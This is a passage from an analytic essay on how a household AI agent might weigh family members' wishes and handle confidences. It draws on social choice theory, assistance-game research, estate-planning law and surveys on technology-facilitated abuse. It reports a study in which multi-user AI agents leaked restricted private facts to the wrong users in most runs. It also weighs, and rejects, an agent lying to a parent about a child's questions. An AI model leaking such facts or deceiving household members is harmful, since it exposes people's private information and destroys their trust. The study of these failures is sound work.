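The best-known argument for adding the scores, rather than combining them another way, is in the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Greaves sets out the three conditions of Harsanyi's theorem in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Each person's preferences must obey the axioms of expected utility theory, which roughly means being consistent about risks. The agent's overall ranking must obey them too. And if everyone finds one option at least as good as another, and somebody finds it better, the agent must rank it higher.

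Each condition looks mild, but together they require the agent to order options by a weighted sum of everyone's scores, with a positive weight for each person. Yang and colleagues' formula uses the same kind of total. A designer can also give larger weights to higher-ranking members of the household.

Harsanyi's second argument was for counting everyone equally. In it, someone chooses how the household should run before learning whether they will be Ana, Ben, Mia or Karl, each equally likely. If they maximize expected utility, they will choose whatever gives the highest average utility. The philosopher John Rawls thought that someone in that position would instead protect whoever ends up worst off.

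Greaves notes that critics also doubt whether the axioms suit a group, even if they suit a person. If Ana and Ben would enjoy a spare concert ticket equally, the sum is no higher if they toss a coin for it than if Ana gets it. Ben would reasonably object if Ana got every ticket for ten years, but the sum would be the same as if they took turns, as long as the enjoyment was the same each time.

### Where the weights come from

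The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If all of Ben's scores were multiplied by three, he would still accept and refuse the same gambles, but the option with the highest total would change from the half deposit to the full one, as the last column of the table shows. So the agent can't tell from Ben's choices alone, however long it watches him, whether his strongest wish deserves a 10 or a 30.

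So the weights have to come from comparing people. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, points out that we do this whenever we give away a concert ticket and ask which friend would enjoy it most. Utilities must be in the same units before we can add them, and Harsanyi accepts that we often misjudge how one person's utility compares with another's, especially when their background differs from ours. But a comparison can be meaningful even if it is mistaken. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, also defends such comparisons, using the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea that the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice could serve as a common unit.

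Another view is that the weights record a moral judgment. Nebel describes the philosopher John Broome's idea that judging whose benefit counts for more determines how the benefits compare. On this view, the agent can't measure Karl's warmth against Ana's comfort until someone decides which matters more. If the family doesn't make that decision, the agent or the company behind it will.

Designers can avoid the judgment by scoring each person's best option 10 and their worst 0. This keeps anyone from gaining influence by sounding desperate. But Ana's worst temperature may make her sweaty while Karl's makes him ill, and both would score 0.

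Scores based on gambles may also measure the wrong thing. If Ana dislikes risk, she will give high scores to safe, middling options, and the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that such scores needn't match how well off she would be. Greaves replies that nobody had a precise quantity in mind for well-being before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to supply one. That is a fair defense of the theorem, but a family would still want to know whether the agent is responding to Ana's needs or to her dislike of risk.

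### Four temperatures, one thermostat

Ana wants 19°C, Ben 20°C, Mia 21°C and Karl 23°C. Suppose each person's discomfort grows with the square of the distance from the temperature they want, so that being two degrees off is four times as bad as being one degree off. The best total is then at the weighted mean of the four wishes,

$$t = \frac{w_1t_1 + w_2t_2 + w_3t_3 + w_4t_4}{w_1 + w_2 + w_3 + w_4}.$$

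With equal weights this is 20.75°C. If Karl counts three times, because cold could harm him, it is 21.5°C.

The weakness is that Ana can lie. If she claims to want 12°C, the equal-weight mean falls to 19°C, exactly what she really wants. Other rules react differently:

| Rule | Everyone is honest | Ana claims 12°C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.75°C | 19°C |
| Mean, with Karl counting three times | 21.5°C | 20.3°C |
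| Halfway between the lowest and highest wish | 21°C | 17.5°C |
| Lower of the two middle wishes | 20°C | 20°C |

In the spirit of Rawls, the third rule keeps the least satisfied person as close as possible to what they want. It is also the easiest rule to manipulate.

If Ana exaggerates, the others will too, and the family's temperature will then depend on the limits the programmer chose for the input field. Suppose the agent uses the mean and accepts any figure from 15°C to 28°C, and everyone keeps adjusting their claim until nobody can gain by changing it. Ana and Ben end up claiming 15°C, Karl 28°C and Mia 26°C. The mean is 21°C, which is what Mia wants. If the agent also accepted figures down to 10°C, the mean would end up at 20°C, which is what Ben wants.

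Taking the lower of the two middle wishes removes the temptation. If Ana names anything up to 20°C, the result stays at 20°C. Naming a higher temperature can only raise it, which she doesn't want. Karl can't gain by naming 30°C either. The rule favors cooler temperatures, since the upper middle wish would be 21°C, but the family can decide before winter whether to use the lower or the upper one.

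The drawback of this protection is that once Karl's figure is above the middle one, raising it further has no effect, so the agent sets 20°C whether he likes warmth or needs it. The reason for aggregating was to count how much people care, and this method doesn't do that. A minimum set outside the vote would help. If Karl's doctor says that he shouldn't sit in rooms below 21°C, the agent can use the voted figure or 21°C, whichever is higher, and nobody can change that minimum by typing a different number.

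### Why false claims are hard to rule out

Ana's trick works against nearly every rule. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that people can sometimes gain by misrepresenting their preferences under any significant voting system that doesn't involve chance. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, states the result exactly. If a rule picks one option from people's rankings without using chance, then someone can manipulate it, it makes someone a dictator, or it allows at most two outcomes.

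For the roof, the agent could avoid manipulation by offering only two choices, $4,000 or nothing, but that would rule out the half deposit, which had the best total. Letting Ana alone decide would return the family to a ranking of its members.

Choosing at random helps only a little. The agent could draw one of the four wishes each evening. Nobody would have a reason to lie, but the family would spend about a quarter of its nights at 23°C and another quarter at 19°C. Gibbard calls such schemes unattractive and shows that every ranking-based scheme that removes the reason to lie is a mixture of similar ones, which pick one person's ballot or a pair of options at random.

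The theorem doesn't rule out using the lower middle wish to set the temperature. It assumes that people might rank the options in any order, but someone who wants 21°C will like 22°C better than 25°C. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Preferences about Mia's bedtime are also single-peaked, but with only two parents voting, the lower middle wish is the earlier hour, so the stricter parent always wins. Preferences about choosing between a care home and a stair lift aren't single-peaked.

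A defender of aggregation can reply that the theorem shows only that lying would sometimes benefit the liar, not that people will lie. Ana would have to claim 12°C in front of her husband, who knows her and might notice the lie. This reply is good when four people state their preferences at a dinner table, but weaker when each types a number into a phone, particularly if the agent keeps the numbers private.

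### Learning from several people at once

People rarely state their preferences as numbers, so an agent has to infer what they want from what they do. Researchers model this as an assistance game, in which a robot acts for a human without knowing at first what the human values. With one human, both want the same outcome, so the human has good reason to teach the robot honestly. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several humans with different values. The robot tries to maximize a combination of everyone's payoffs, such as their sum, while each human tries to maximize their own payoff, so a human may gain by teaching the robot something false.

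Fickinger and colleagues showed this with two simulated people on a small grid. Each demonstrated a path, and the robot inferred from both paths what to pursue. The second person did best by demonstrating honestly when the two people's tastes overlapped, but when they had nothing in common, the second person did better by taking a path they didn't prefer, to get the robot to favor what they wanted. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), a second paper from the same group, shows that a computer can work out the most effective misleading path very quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation won't stop people from misleading the robot.

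Even honest demonstrations can mislead an agent. In the first paper's "bandit apprentice" game, named after slot machines, every person knows what each lever is worth to them. In each round, the agent either lets one person pull a lever or pulls one itself. It sees which lever a person chose but never what they got from it. Suppose the levers are 19°C, 21°C and 23°C. Ana values them at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Karl at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Ana always picks 19°C and Karl always picks 23°C, so the agent never sees anyone choose 21°C, although its total of 0.8 beats the 0.6 of either alternative. Watching only favorite choices is enough when the agent serves one person, but with several people it can keep losing value for as long as it runs.

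### Making a false claim costly

Shared control gives people a reason to be honest because they have to live with the results of what they demonstrate. If Ana sets the thermostat to 12°C to fool the agent, she has to spend the evening at that temperature.

In the version that Fickinger and colleagues analyzed, each person gets *T* turns, and then the agent acts once, choosing the option that is the favorite of the most people. It takes each person's favorite to be whatever they chose most often. Let *C* be an upper limit on what any option is worth to anyone, and let *ε* be the smallest gap between a person's best and second-best options. Honesty is then everyone's best strategy if

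$$T > \frac{2C}{\varepsilon}.$$

To change what the agent believes, a person has to lie on about half their turns, and each lie loses them at least *ε*. The most they can gain from the agent's single action is *C*. If options are worth up to 1 and the gap *ε* is 0.1, each person needs more than 20 turns for the losses from lying to outweigh any possible gain. Ana, Ben, Mia and Karl would have to take turns for at least 84 evenings before the agent may choose the temperature for one evening.

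The second paper generalizes the idea and calls a mechanism "collegial" if people get enough of their rewards through their own actions. Each person's demonstration counts *β* times as much to them as the robot's later action. If rewards are whole numbers up to *M*, every mechanism is safe from manipulation if *β* is greater than *M*. If they aren't whole numbers, *β* must be greater than *M* divided by the smallest gap between the best reward and the next.

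Smaller penalties for lying also encourage honesty. Suppose three people vote on three options, with ties broken at random, and Mia values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the other two have each voted for a different one of her less preferred options, an honest vote produces a three-way tie worth about 0.33 to her on average. Voting for her second choice gets her 0.4, so she does better by lying. But if she also has to live once with the option she votes for, lying loses her 0.1 there and gains her only about 0.07 in the group vote. Fickinger and colleagues calculated that this requirement reduces the share of possible preferences that make lying worthwhile from a third to a ninth.

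These results depend on the agent doing little compared with the people, but families buy an agent to do much of the work for them. The results also apply poorly to the thermostat, because when Ana sits at 12°C to make her point, Karl has to as well. Showing a preference by giving something up works better when only the person showing it loses out, such as when Mia spends her own allowance or gives up her own Saturday.

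Even if people honestly named their favorite temperatures, the robot still wouldn't learn about the 21°C compromise. Both papers therefore add a procedure in which the robot carries out a person's choice only the first time that person makes it, so people work down their lists and reveal how they rank the options. In the worst case, the best possible total for the household exceeds the total under this procedure by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of options.

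### Work since 2025

More recent research has studied the same problem but hasn't solved it for families. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, describes several 2025 papers on how people can misreport their preferences to influence a model that learns from a group. Two of those papers study ways to encourage truthful reports. The survey also notes that methods that add up different groups' welfare behave very differently depending on the formula, as the thermostat does. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets a person's preferences change over time, but only in a sequence fixed before the game begins, and the game still has one human and one assistant.

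*Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) studies how much people choose to tell an AI system that represents them in a group, when telling it things is a burden. If two people's preferences conflict, one starts revealing hers once the other has revealed enough of his. She tends to stay quiet and rely on him if they agree. Ana and Karl might therefore tell the agent more and more about the heating, while Mia, who also likes it warm, leaves the talking to her grandfather. An agent that added up what it had heard would undercount the people who prefer warmth.

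### When the members expect different things

Harsanyi's fixed weights can rule out a plan that everyone prefers when people disagree about facts as well as wishes. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks how a domestic robot should compromise between the commands of a couple who bought it together. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show the same result with a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If their robot always splits it, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second plan before they see the cake, but a robot can't carry it out if it keeps the same weights whatever the color.

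Their theorem concerns Pareto-optimal agents, those whose plan can't be made better for one person without making it worse for another. Such an agent must judge each person's interests using that person's own beliefs, and multiply each person's weight by the probability that person had given to what the agent then observed.

Suppose Ana gives the old boiler an 80% chance of surviving the winter and Ben gives it 20%. They start with equal weights, and the boiler fails. Ana had given failure a 20% chance and Ben 80%, so his wishes now count four times as much as hers in everything the agent does, including decisions about Mia's phone. Under the theorem, the new weights work like the outcome of a bet that Ana would have been glad to make because she expected to win it, even though being right about a boiler doesn't qualify Ben to set a bedtime.

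The result assumes that each spouse knows what the other believes and still disagrees. If Ben has spoken to a heating engineer and Ana hasn't, she should ask what he heard before betting against him. Critch lists this assumption among the theory's limits, along with the incentive to exaggerate. Critch also points out that serving one person and ignoring the other is Pareto-optimal, so Pareto optimality alone isn't enough.

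A household also has less reason to settle bets than the theorem suggests. Greaves cites the argument that people should have the final say over their own tastes, but that their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference. An agent that can look up how often boilers of that age fail should tell both spouses what it finds and use the best estimate. Critch and Russell add that such arrangements work only if people stay willing to honor them after losing. Ana's share has fallen from a half to a fifth, and she can unplug the agent if she no longer accepts the arrangement.

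### A family is not one buyer

A simpler method is to skip the individual scores and infer what "the family" wants from what it buys. Economists long modeled households this way, with one budget and one set of preferences. In such a model, it doesn't matter which member receives a dollar, because all income is pooled.

Manser and Brown, in *Marriage and Household Decision-Making* (1980), and McElroy and Horney, in *Nash-Bargained Household Decisions* (1981), modeled couples as two people who bargain. What each gets depends on their fallback, meaning how well off they would be if the marriage ended. In the standard version, the couple chooses the option that maximizes

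$$(U_A - d_A)(U_B - d_B),$$

where *U<sub>A</sub>* and *U<sub>B</sub>* are the spouses' scores for the option, and *d<sub>A</sub>* and *d<sub>B</sub>* are the two fallbacks. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing $600 a month of spending money and value each dollar equally. If each could count on $100 without an agreement, they would take $300 each. If Ana could count on $300 and Ben still on $100, she would get $400 and he would get $200, though neither had changed their tastes.

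Lundberg and Pollak, in *Separate Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market* (1993), proposed a more everyday fallback than divorce. Couples who can't agree usually stay married, and each spouse keeps to the tasks and money that custom assigns them. Who receives a payment therefore matters even when neither spouse is thinking of divorce.

In the late 1970s, the United Kingdom replaced a tax allowance for children, which had mostly raised fathers' take-home pay, with a child benefit paid to mothers. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales, in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (1997), found that families then spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. Comparing spending before and after the reform can't fully rule out the effects of other changes in those years, but the result is hard to explain if each family had a single set of preferences.

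An agent that infers a single family preference from bank statements would therefore partly be learning who controls the money. Receipts from the McGuire farm would have suggested that the couple didn't care about bathrooms or new coats, even though Lydia had been asking for a furnace. If the agent then bought what the receipts suggested, it would keep putting Charles's wishes ahead of hers. It should attribute wishes to individuals, and treat a purchase as evidence about whoever was free to make it.

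The agent also changes what each spouse gets if they don't agree. If it leaves the money alone when they disagree, Ana loses little by holding out, and the "preferences" it later observes will partly reflect her holding out.

### What should stay out of the total

Even a perfect measure of everybody's wishes would include some that perhaps shouldn't count. Suppose that telling the family that Karl skipped a pill scores −10 for Karl and +4 each for Ana, Ben and Mia. The total is +2, so the agent tells them. The law protects Karl's right to decide against a worried son, but adding up the scores overrides that right once enough people are worried.

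Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, defends letting each person decide a few personal matters regardless of what others want, such as whether to sleep on their back or their belly. He shows that even this conflicts with giving people what they unanimously prefer. Econlib retells his example of two men, Prude and Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, and his second is to read it himself.

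If what each man reads is his own business, nobody reading the book is better than Prude reading it, and Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. Each option is worse than one of the others, so no choice respects both men's private decisions and their shared preference.

One answer is to count only what people want for themselves and ignore their wishes about other people's private lives. That would remove Ana's, Ben's and Mia's +4 if all they want is to know. It is less clear whether to ignore Ben's wish if he wants to know because he would have to drive Karl to the hospital, since that affects his life too. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds a version of Sen's conflict in the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, and argues that restricting which preferences people may have does not easily resolve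 it.

Another answer is to apply the total to rules instead of single acts. The family might score "adults control their own medical information" well above "the majority decides", because each adult would want that protection. The agent would then keep Karl's pills private even on a day when telling the others would score higher. This is the better answer for a household, but it uses aggregation to choose who has authority over what. The total then decides only the remaining questions, such as the thermostat setting.

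### Wishes that dependence has shaped

Karl may ask for less than he wants because he lives in his son's house. If he asks for 20°C to keep the bill down, the mean falls from 20.75°C to 20°C, and the agent records all four people as reasonably satisfied. Mia may likewise ask only for what she thinks her parents will allow. Adding up stated wishes favors people who are used to getting their way and comfortable asking for it.

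The agent could try to count what Karl would want if he didn't feel like a burden. But it would be guessing, as a son does when he explains away his father's refusal.

The agent can reduce the guesswork by telling Karl in private what the extra warmth would cost, then asking what he prefers. He may be imagining $100 a month when the true figure is $15. If he knows that and still prefers 20°C, the agent should record 20°C as his wish. He can also waive the 21°C minimum that his doctor suggested, because it exists for his sake.

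## What the agent may tell one member about another

The agent's private conversation with Karl about the heating bill stays private only if Ben can't work out how it ended, and the temperature alone could give it away. Suppose the agent sets the mean of all four wishes, 20.75°C, and Ben knows that Ana asked for 19°C and Mia for 21°C. He asked for 20°C himself, so he can calculate his father's wish:

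$$4 \times 20.75 - (19 + 20 + 21) = 23.$$

If the agent used the lower of the two middle wishes, it would set 20°C, and Ben would learn only that Karl wanted at least 20°C.

The five positions differ on secrets because they are modeled on human helpers who handle information differently. A trustee must tell beneficiaries about their own interests, and a court penalized the trustees in *McNeil* for keeping Hank uninformed. A lawyer who acts for two spouses together usually shares with each what the other says about their joint affairs. A personal agent keeps its one principal's confidences. A household agent does all three jobs, so it should tell both spouses what is in the joint account but should not tell either of them whether Karl took his pills.

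Joint consent requires the most disclosure, because Ana can't properly approve the roof deposit if Ben has hidden that it is non-refundable. A ranking of members doesn't settle what the agent may tell each of them unless it also includes rules about who may read what. In practice, the administrator may be able to read everything.

### Two answers to a husband's secret

Lawyers have debated this question most closely in cases where one spouse hides something while both are making wills. In *A. v. B. v. Hill Wallack* (1999), a husband and wife hired a New Jersey law firm to plan their estates. Each planned to leave everything to the other, so the wife's property could eventually pass to any child her husband had.

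Three months later, another woman hired the same firm to sue the husband as the father of her child. The firm's check for conflicts missed the connection because a clerk had misspelled the couple's surname, and the husband said nothing. His wife still didn't know about the child when the couple signed their wills.

When the firm discovered the problem, it stopped acting for the mother. It wrote to the husband that unless he told his wife about the child, it would tell her the child existed, but not who the child was. He went to court to stop it. In a unanimous opinion by Justice Pollock, the New Jersey Supreme Court let the firm tell her. New Jersey allows lawyers to reveal a confidence to repair the effects of a fraud that a client used their services to commit, and the court treated the husband's silence as a fraud on his wife. The firm had also learned the secret from the mother's case,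 not from him in confidence. Both spouses had signed letters warning that information from one could become available to the other, although the letters didn't expressly permit the firm to pass it on.

The Florida Bar reached the opposite result in Advisory Opinion 95-4, which it approved in 1997. In that case, a husband told the couple's longtime lawyer that he had secretly changed his will to benefit a woman he was having an affair with. *Joint Representation of Spouses in Estate Planning*, a Florida Bar Journal article that quotes the opinion at length, explains that the lawyer may not tell the wife and must stop representing both of them in the matter. The Florida committee considered letting the lawyer decide whether to tell her, as several professional bodies recommended, but concluded that lawyers needed "an unambiguous rule".

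The two results are a little closer than they look, because Florida had no fraud exception like New Jersey's, the husband in its hypothetical had confided in the lawyer himself, and the couple had signed no letters. But they still disagree about whom to protect. New Jersey protects a wife who is making decisions on false information, while Florida protects anyone who confides in a lawyer, including people with better reasons for secrecy than this husband had.

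A household agent could draw on both Florida's and New Jersey's approaches. Florida's preference for a fixed rule suits software that handles thousands of confidences, because family members need to know in advance what it will repeat. New Jersey's concern about misused services also applies. If Ben has hidden a $5,000 debt and asks the agent to draw up a joint budget with Ana, the agent shouldn't finish a budget that it knows will mislead her. It can tell Ben that it will help only if he discloses the debt.

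Some secrets between spouses matter less. Pollock quotes two examples from a draft restatement of the law governing lawyers, both about a husband who wants to set up a trust for a child his wife doesn't know about. If the money would otherwise have gone to charity, her own plans don't change and the lawyer may keep the secret. If the trust would seriously reduce what she expects to inherit, the lawyer must withdraw and may warn her. By that test, the agent can help Ben hide a birthday present he buys with his own spending money, but not one that takes the joint savings below Ana's floor.

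### Agree on the rule before anyone confides

Both disputes would have been easier if the couples had settled beforehand what the lawyer would share. Pollock advises lawyers to agree explicitly with clients at the start whether to share everything or keep separate confidences. An early draft of the Florida opinion required lawyers to explain their policy to every couple. The final version dropped the requirement but accepted that the conversation could prevent trouble. *Multiple Representation in Estate Planning* (2022) notes that some lawyers arrange to keep discretion over separate confidences, while others prefer clients to agree that all information will be shared.

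A household needs different rules for different subjects. The family might start with these:

| Information | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Joint account and payments from it | Ana and Ben |
| Karl's pills | Karl, and anyone he names |
| Mia's health questions | Mia, unless there is serious danger |
| Appointments | Everyone sees the time. Only the person concerned sees the reason. |
| Reasons for a decision | Everyone it affects, without another person's private details |

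The last row limits who can read parts of the log that a reviewer needs. When the agent logs why the house is warmer, it can record that it took a medical need into account and keep the details in a part of the log that only Karl and a reviewer he accepts can open.

One explanation during setup won't be enough, as with other consent given by a click. The husband in the Florida example told his secret before the lawyer could warn him. An agent can do better by showing, before anyone types, who can read the conversation. If Ana later changes the rule, the change should apply only to what people say afterwards.

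### What Mia may keep private

Ben's authority over Mia's treatment doesn't entitle him to a weekly report of her health questions, and the report could also mislead him. A 15-year-old who asks whether a pill causes headaches may be taking it, thinking about taking it, or helping a friend, but Ben would read the question as news about his daughter.

A report would also change what she asks. If she knows her father reads everything, she will probably take embarrassing questions to a worse source. Limiting the report to topics wouldn't help much, since "two questions about pregnancy" reveals nearly as much as the questions themselves.

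Ben has a serious argument too. He is responsible for her, and he can't help with an eating disorder he doesn't know about. Teenagers do hide things that grow more dangerous the longer they stay hidden. That supports telling him about dangers, but a weekly report would mostly cover things that aren't dangerous.

Wen, Liu and Yao (2025), in *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety*, interviewed 13 American parents, each with a child aged 13 to 15, and had each pair plan the agents they would want. Some of the teenagers liked the idea of raising a difficult subject with an AI before a parent. The parents accepted this but wanted the family to talk directly in the end. One father thought that information given to a therapist-like agent shouldn't automatically reach the others.

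Wen and colleagues used these sessions to design a system with separate memories for a household manager, a tutor and a therapist. If a teenager mentions something like self-harm, the therapist agent first explains that the parents need to know and helps the teenager prepare to tell them. It tells the parents itself only if the teenager hasn't done so within an agreed period, or at once if the danger is immediate. The families only imagined using such agents, and nobody has tested the design. Parents also set the threshold for disclosure, so if Ben set it at "anything about sex", Mia would have almost no privacy left. The company should therefore limit how low parents can set it.

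Florida's *Rule 4-1.6* on lawyers' confidentiality offers a better threshold. It requires lawyers to reveal what they reasonably believe is necessary to prevent death or substantial bodily harm, and forbids them to reveal more. If Mia says she has swallowed a packet of painkillers, the agent should urge her to call emergency services and should immediately tell a parent what she took and when, but not what she asked about contraception in May. The rule also requires lawyers to report any crime a client is about to commit. That requirement would be too broad for a teenager, because the agent would have to report every plan to drink a beer at a party.

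A safety exception also needs a rule for who receives the warning. If Mia says a parent is hurting her, the agent mustn't send the warning to that parent. It should help her reach another trusted adult or a child protection service.

Mia must know about all of this before she asks her first question. Otherwise the agent would invite her to confide and then pass on what she said. Advance notice lets her hide something dangerous by taking it elsewhere, but secret reporting would probably work only once. As soon as Ben raised something she had told only the agent, she would know how he had heard.

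### Silence, refusal and denial

Suppose the agent keeps Mia's questions private. It still has to do something when Ben asks whether she had any this week.

The agent could say nothing, but Ben might then assume there was nothing to report, as he would if the messages about his father's pills stopped. Florida's committee faced the same problem. In its draft opinion, it told the lawyer to withdraw and cite only "professional obligations". Critics objected that such a vague reason could deceive the wife about how much her interests were threatened, and the final opinion requires the lawyer to tell both spouses that a conflict of interest has arisen. The committee admitted that this might lead the wife to guess the secret.

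An open refusal is honest, but it can also give the answer away. Suppose Mia asks a health question in one week out of five, and the agent refuses to answer Ben in all of those weeks. Let *r* be the chance that it also refuses in a week when she asked nothing. When Ben hears a refusal, the probability that she asked something is

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8r}.$$

If the agent refuses only when it has something to hide, *r* is 0 and Ben can be certain when it refuses. If it also refuses in half of the other weeks, the probability is one in three. If it refuses every week, the probability stays at Ben's original one in five. So the agent should always give the same answer, as it does about Karl's pills. Ideally, it should also explain that it doesn't report on Mia's health questions but will alert a parent if she is in serious danger.

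A false denial would hide the most at first, but Ben may act on it. If Mia has fainted twice and asked the agent why, telling Ben "no questions this week" could persuade him to cancel her checkup. Once he discovers the lie, he also has no reason to believe the agent when it says the oven is off. Mia would also learn that the agent lies to people in her family.

The best argument for letting the agent lie is that some users are in danger from someone at home. A partner who permits no secrets may treat a refusal to answer as a confession and punish it. Even then, it would be safer than lying for the agent to keep no history of conversations about abuse or legal help, for any user, and to say so publicly. It could then truthfully tell anyone who asked that it has no such records. This protects people only if it is true in every household, including those where nobody is in danger.

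### Information that leaks without anyone asking

An agent that correctly refuses to answer Ben's question may still put "Mia, clinic, 16:00" in the family's morning brief. The brief should include the time, because somebody may need to drive her, but not the word "clinic".

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity explains the difference. It holds that information should flow by the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, so passing on the same fact can be fine in one setting and a violation in another. The sender, the recipient and the person the information concerns all matter. The law sometimes also treats what spouses say differently depending on the setting. In a lawsuit between spouses who shared a lawyer, Florida's evidence rules let them use what either told that lawyer. But according to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Kinsella v. Kinsella*, one spouse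 can't force disclosure of what the other said in joint therapy.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems shared by several people respect such norms. Its 265 workplace scenarios included scheduling meetings and discharging hospital patients. Each scenario specified which facts the task needed and which users were entitled to see each fact. Every task could be finished without a violation, and all the users were cooperative. The study tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with firm instructions to protect privacy.

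In every combination of model and system, between 79.6% and 100% of runs failed. A run failed if the system used a fact it shouldn't have, exposed a fact to the wrong user, or missed a fact the task needed. The 100% figures for one agent serving everybody are not very informative, because Gupta and colleagues counted anything such an agent held as exposed to all its users. The share of unsuitable information that surfaced is a fairer comparison. It averaged 36.8% with a single agent, 26.4% when each user had a separate agent and all messages went through a coordinator, and 19.0% when the separate agents talked to one another directly.

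Shared memory undid part of that gain. With GPT-5.6 Sol and one agent per user, between 14.9% and 28.0% of restricted facts reached the wrong users, depending on how strictly the prompt demanded privacy. When each agent also had a private memory and access to a common one, the share rose to between 35.6% and 50.0%. The memory made the agents more useful because they gathered more of the facts they needed. They also sent fewer messages, so fewer facts leaked through messages, but more leaked through the memory.

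In the single-agent system, GPT-5.6 Sol leaked 0.2% of personal details that had nothing to do with the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to something it needed. For example, in "Mia can't come at four because she is at the clinic", the task needs the fact that Mia is unavailable, and the clinic visit is the private detail attached to it. Two filters that checked what the model passed on cut the leaks from 24.8% to about 6%, but they also reduced the share of needed facts that got through from 97.0% to below 78%.

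Families differ from offices, and these scenarios were designed to tempt the agent into disclosing information. A household also needs less coordination than a hospital ward, so the agent can share less. It is safer to keep a separate memory for each person and copy only facts stripped of private details, such as "Mia is busy at four", into the shared one.

### Partners who use technology to control each other

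Everyone in Gupta's scenarios meant well. That isn't true of every home.

The newest figures come from a German advocacy group's survey of 175 professionals at women's shelters and counselling services. *Die Hälfte aller gewalttätigen Partner greift auch mit Technik an* (Schwarzbeck, 2026) reports that 51% of their consultations involved abuse through technology, but the police assume that the internet plays a part in about 13% of partner violence cases.

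The survey counted how often each form of abuse came up per 100 consultations involving technology, and one consultation could include several forms. A Chinese-language article about it, *伴侶與家人之間的數位暴力與手機內建的檢查* (2026), gives 91.2 mentions of abusers getting into a woman's accounts or using her phone. Bluetooth trackers came up 6.3 times and stalkerware, meaning apps that secretly monitor a phone, 2.8 times. Schwarzbeck gives 3.2 for smart-home devices.

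These figures are the professionals' estimates for the previous four weeks, not answers from the women. *Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026) adds that professionals already interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond. It still says its figures are probably too low, because staff can miss the signs and victims may be too ashamed to mention the abuse.

A household agent connects a person's messages, calendar, money and home, so somebody who controls it has much of what the abusers in the survey got from accounts and phones. For that reason, the low number for smart-home devices shouldn't reassure makers of household agents.

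Control over money can look like ordinary household administration. Surviving Economic Abuse's *SEA 2026 Young People’s Impact Poll* (2026) asked 2,000 women aged 16 to 24 in the UK about partners who controlled access to a woman's bank account or kept her from having the log-in details for key accounts. But in many harmonious couples, one person keeps all the passwords because the other can't be bothered, so the arrangement alone doesn't show whether one partner is controlling the other.

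Some people don't object to being watched, or say they don't. Australia's online safety regulator found that men and younger people were more likely to accept constant messaging and location tracking in a relationship (eSafety's *Track harass repeat attitudes around tech based coercive control* (2025)). An agent that relies only on a partner's agreement to tracking may therefore miss how that agreement came about. An earlier national survey by the Australian women's safety research organisation ANROWS (2022) found that half of adults had experienced technology-facilitated abuse at some point, from a partner or anyone else. Women reported abuse by a current or former partner more often than men did (40% compared with 32%).

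In *Slowly, Over Time, You Completely Lose Yourself*, five interviewees described control through technology, including a partner who logged in to one woman's accounts to keep track of her. Men interviewed for *Experiences and Impacts of Intimate Partner Violence Against Men in Northern Ireland* also reported monitoring, sometimes through smart devices, and for some of them "keeping the peace" became more important than making their own choices. *Still unsafe* describes abusers who remotely changed the temperature at home to make victims doubt their own minds, and blames designers who assumed a "harmonious household". Changing the thermostat without telling anyone is convenient in such a household but frightening for someone who lives with an abuser.

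### When the administrator is the abuser

Suppose now that Ben set up the agent, administers it, and uses it to control Ana. The five positions protect her to very different degrees:

| Position | What Ben can do | What still protects Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Give orders and demand reports on her | Only rules that the company doesn't let him change |
| Impartial trustee | Have his wishes weighed against hers, and supply most of the facts | A duty to prevent harm, if somebody outside can enforce it |
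| Joint consent | Veto her spending and frighten her into approving his | Very little, unless she can leave without his approval |
| Divided authority | Keep a say over the money and the heating | Her messages, health and movements are hers to share |
| Aggregation | Gain from the fact that she asks for less than she wants | Minimums that no total can override |

Joint consent works less well here than in the roof dispute. If Ana needs $300 from the joint account for a hotel, the rule requires the agent to ask Ben. Letting a friend or relative decide may not help either, because the Northern Irish study also describes abusers who turned family and friends against their victims.

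An agent that shares information as impartially as a trustee can still do harm. Telling both spouses everything relevant is fair when they disagree about a roof. But Ana's search for a flat is relevant to Ben only because she wants to get away from him, and telling him about it could harm her.

Dividing authority by subject protects her best, as long as Ben can't change how the subjects are divided. As administrator, he should be able to pay for the subscription and connect a new lamp, but not open another adult's conversations, reset her password or turn on reports about where she is. The company has to enforce those limits in the software, because a written household rule would only work if Ben followed it.

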